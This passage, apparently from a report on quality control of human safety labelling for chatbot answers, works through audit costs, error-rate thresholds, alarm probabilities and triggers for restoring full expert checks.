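Suppose the company labels 10,000 answers a month and each missed unsafe answer costs it $167. The second rater is worth keeping, because correcting a missed answer this way costs $87. An expert check costs $5, so experts should check every answer that both raters labelled safe only if more than 3% of those checks would find an error ($5/$167). In the first month, 2% of the experts' checks found errors, but the confidence interval extends above 4%, so one month of data is not enough to decide.

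The company could begin with three months of full auditing, in which experts check 300 both-safe and 100 both-unsafe answers each month. The decision then depends on the number of confirmed errors in the 900 both-safe checks.

| Errors in 900 checks | What the company can conclude with 95% confidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | The rate is below 3% | Consider a smaller audit |
| 19 to 36 | Nothing about which side of 3% the rate is on | Continue the full audit |
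| 37 or more | The rate is above 3% | Check every both-safe answer until the cause is fixed |

A team with a true rate of 1% would almost certainly qualify for the smaller audit, and one with 4% almost never would. At 2%, a team would qualify only about 56% of the time.

If the result is 37 or more, the company should look for a common cause before blaming individual raters. Deming's impression from experience was that about 85% of the problems he saw came from the system management had set up. Rewriting an unclear guideline could remove more errors than replacing a rater.

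The smaller audit might cover 100 both-safe and 30 both-unsafe answers a month. The table shows how quickly each audit would detect a rise in the error rate among both-safe answers.

| True rate | Chance of an alarm each month: 300 checks, 11 or more errors | Chance of an alarm each month: 100 checks, 5 or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 4% | 5% |
| 4% | 66% | 37% |
| 6% | 97% | 72% |

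If the rate doubled to 4%, the full audit would raise an alarm after about 1.5 months on average and the smaller one after about 2.7. The raters would miss about 220 more unsafe answers during the extra delay, at a cost of nearly $37,000. The smaller audit saves $1,350 a month, so it is worthwhile only if the rate doubles less than about once every 27 months. When missed errors are this expensive, a company with little experience of its raters should probably keep the full audit.

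The company would save more by using the second rater less, since that rater costs $5,000 a month before disputes. If missed unsafe answers cost less than $87 each and false alarms cost nothing, the company can let one rater label most answers and give a random 10% to a second. About 2.8% of the lone rater's "safe" labels would then be wrong, compared with 2.0% when two raters agree, so the company would have to recalculate its alarm threshold. It should keep the expert audit in any case.

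For decades, industrial inspectors have checked less after a good record, including under formal switching rules. Klie and colleagues also advise that projects can check a smaller share once their procedures have settled, but they set no threshold and note that few studies have measured the effects of such practices. The confidence limits and alarm rates above are calculated, while the three-month trial and the choice of 100 checks are judgements.

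### When to restore the checks

As under the factory rules, the company should return to the full audit when working conditions change, without waiting for errors to appear.

| Trigger | Reason for concern | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New raters | They may make different errors from the raters in the audit | Long practice in census offices, which sometimes checked all of a beginner's work |
| New guidelines | All the raters may misread a new rule in the same way | Expert advice and individual cases |
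| New chatbot version | Its wrong answers may be more persuasive | Experiments in which raters accepted more wrong answers after a model's training |
| Share of unsafe answers rises or falls by half | The number of shared errors changes even if the raters do not | Arithmetic; the size of the change is a judgement |
| Agreement rises suddenly | Raters may be copying the same AI tool | Arithmetic, plus reports that some contractors use AI |
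| Five or more errors in 100 checks | The error rate may have risen | Arithmetic |

After changing its guidelines, the company may also need to relabel older answers. Klie and colleagues warn that large changes can make earlier labels inconsistent with later ones. When new raters join, experts should sample enough of their labels to judge the newcomers separately, because a few new raters can do badly without changing the team's average much.

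A change in the share of unsafe answers is easy to overlook. Suppose this share doubles while the raters continue to catch the same proportion of unsafe answers. About 376 unsafe answers will then get past both raters, and the error rate among answers both rated safe will rise from 2.0% to 4.2%, but agreement will fall only from 97% to 95.6%. If the share halves instead, agreement will rise to 97.7% although the raters are no better than before. A manager who relied on agreement might then cut checks just as the company introduced a chatbot with new kinds of unsafe answers.

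Gradual drift may not set off any of these triggers, because it has no starting date. The company can use trend scoring each quarter to detect it, and return to the full audit if raters now call many of the old unsafe answers safe. It can cut the audit again after three more months that meet the original standard, counting only checks made since the change.
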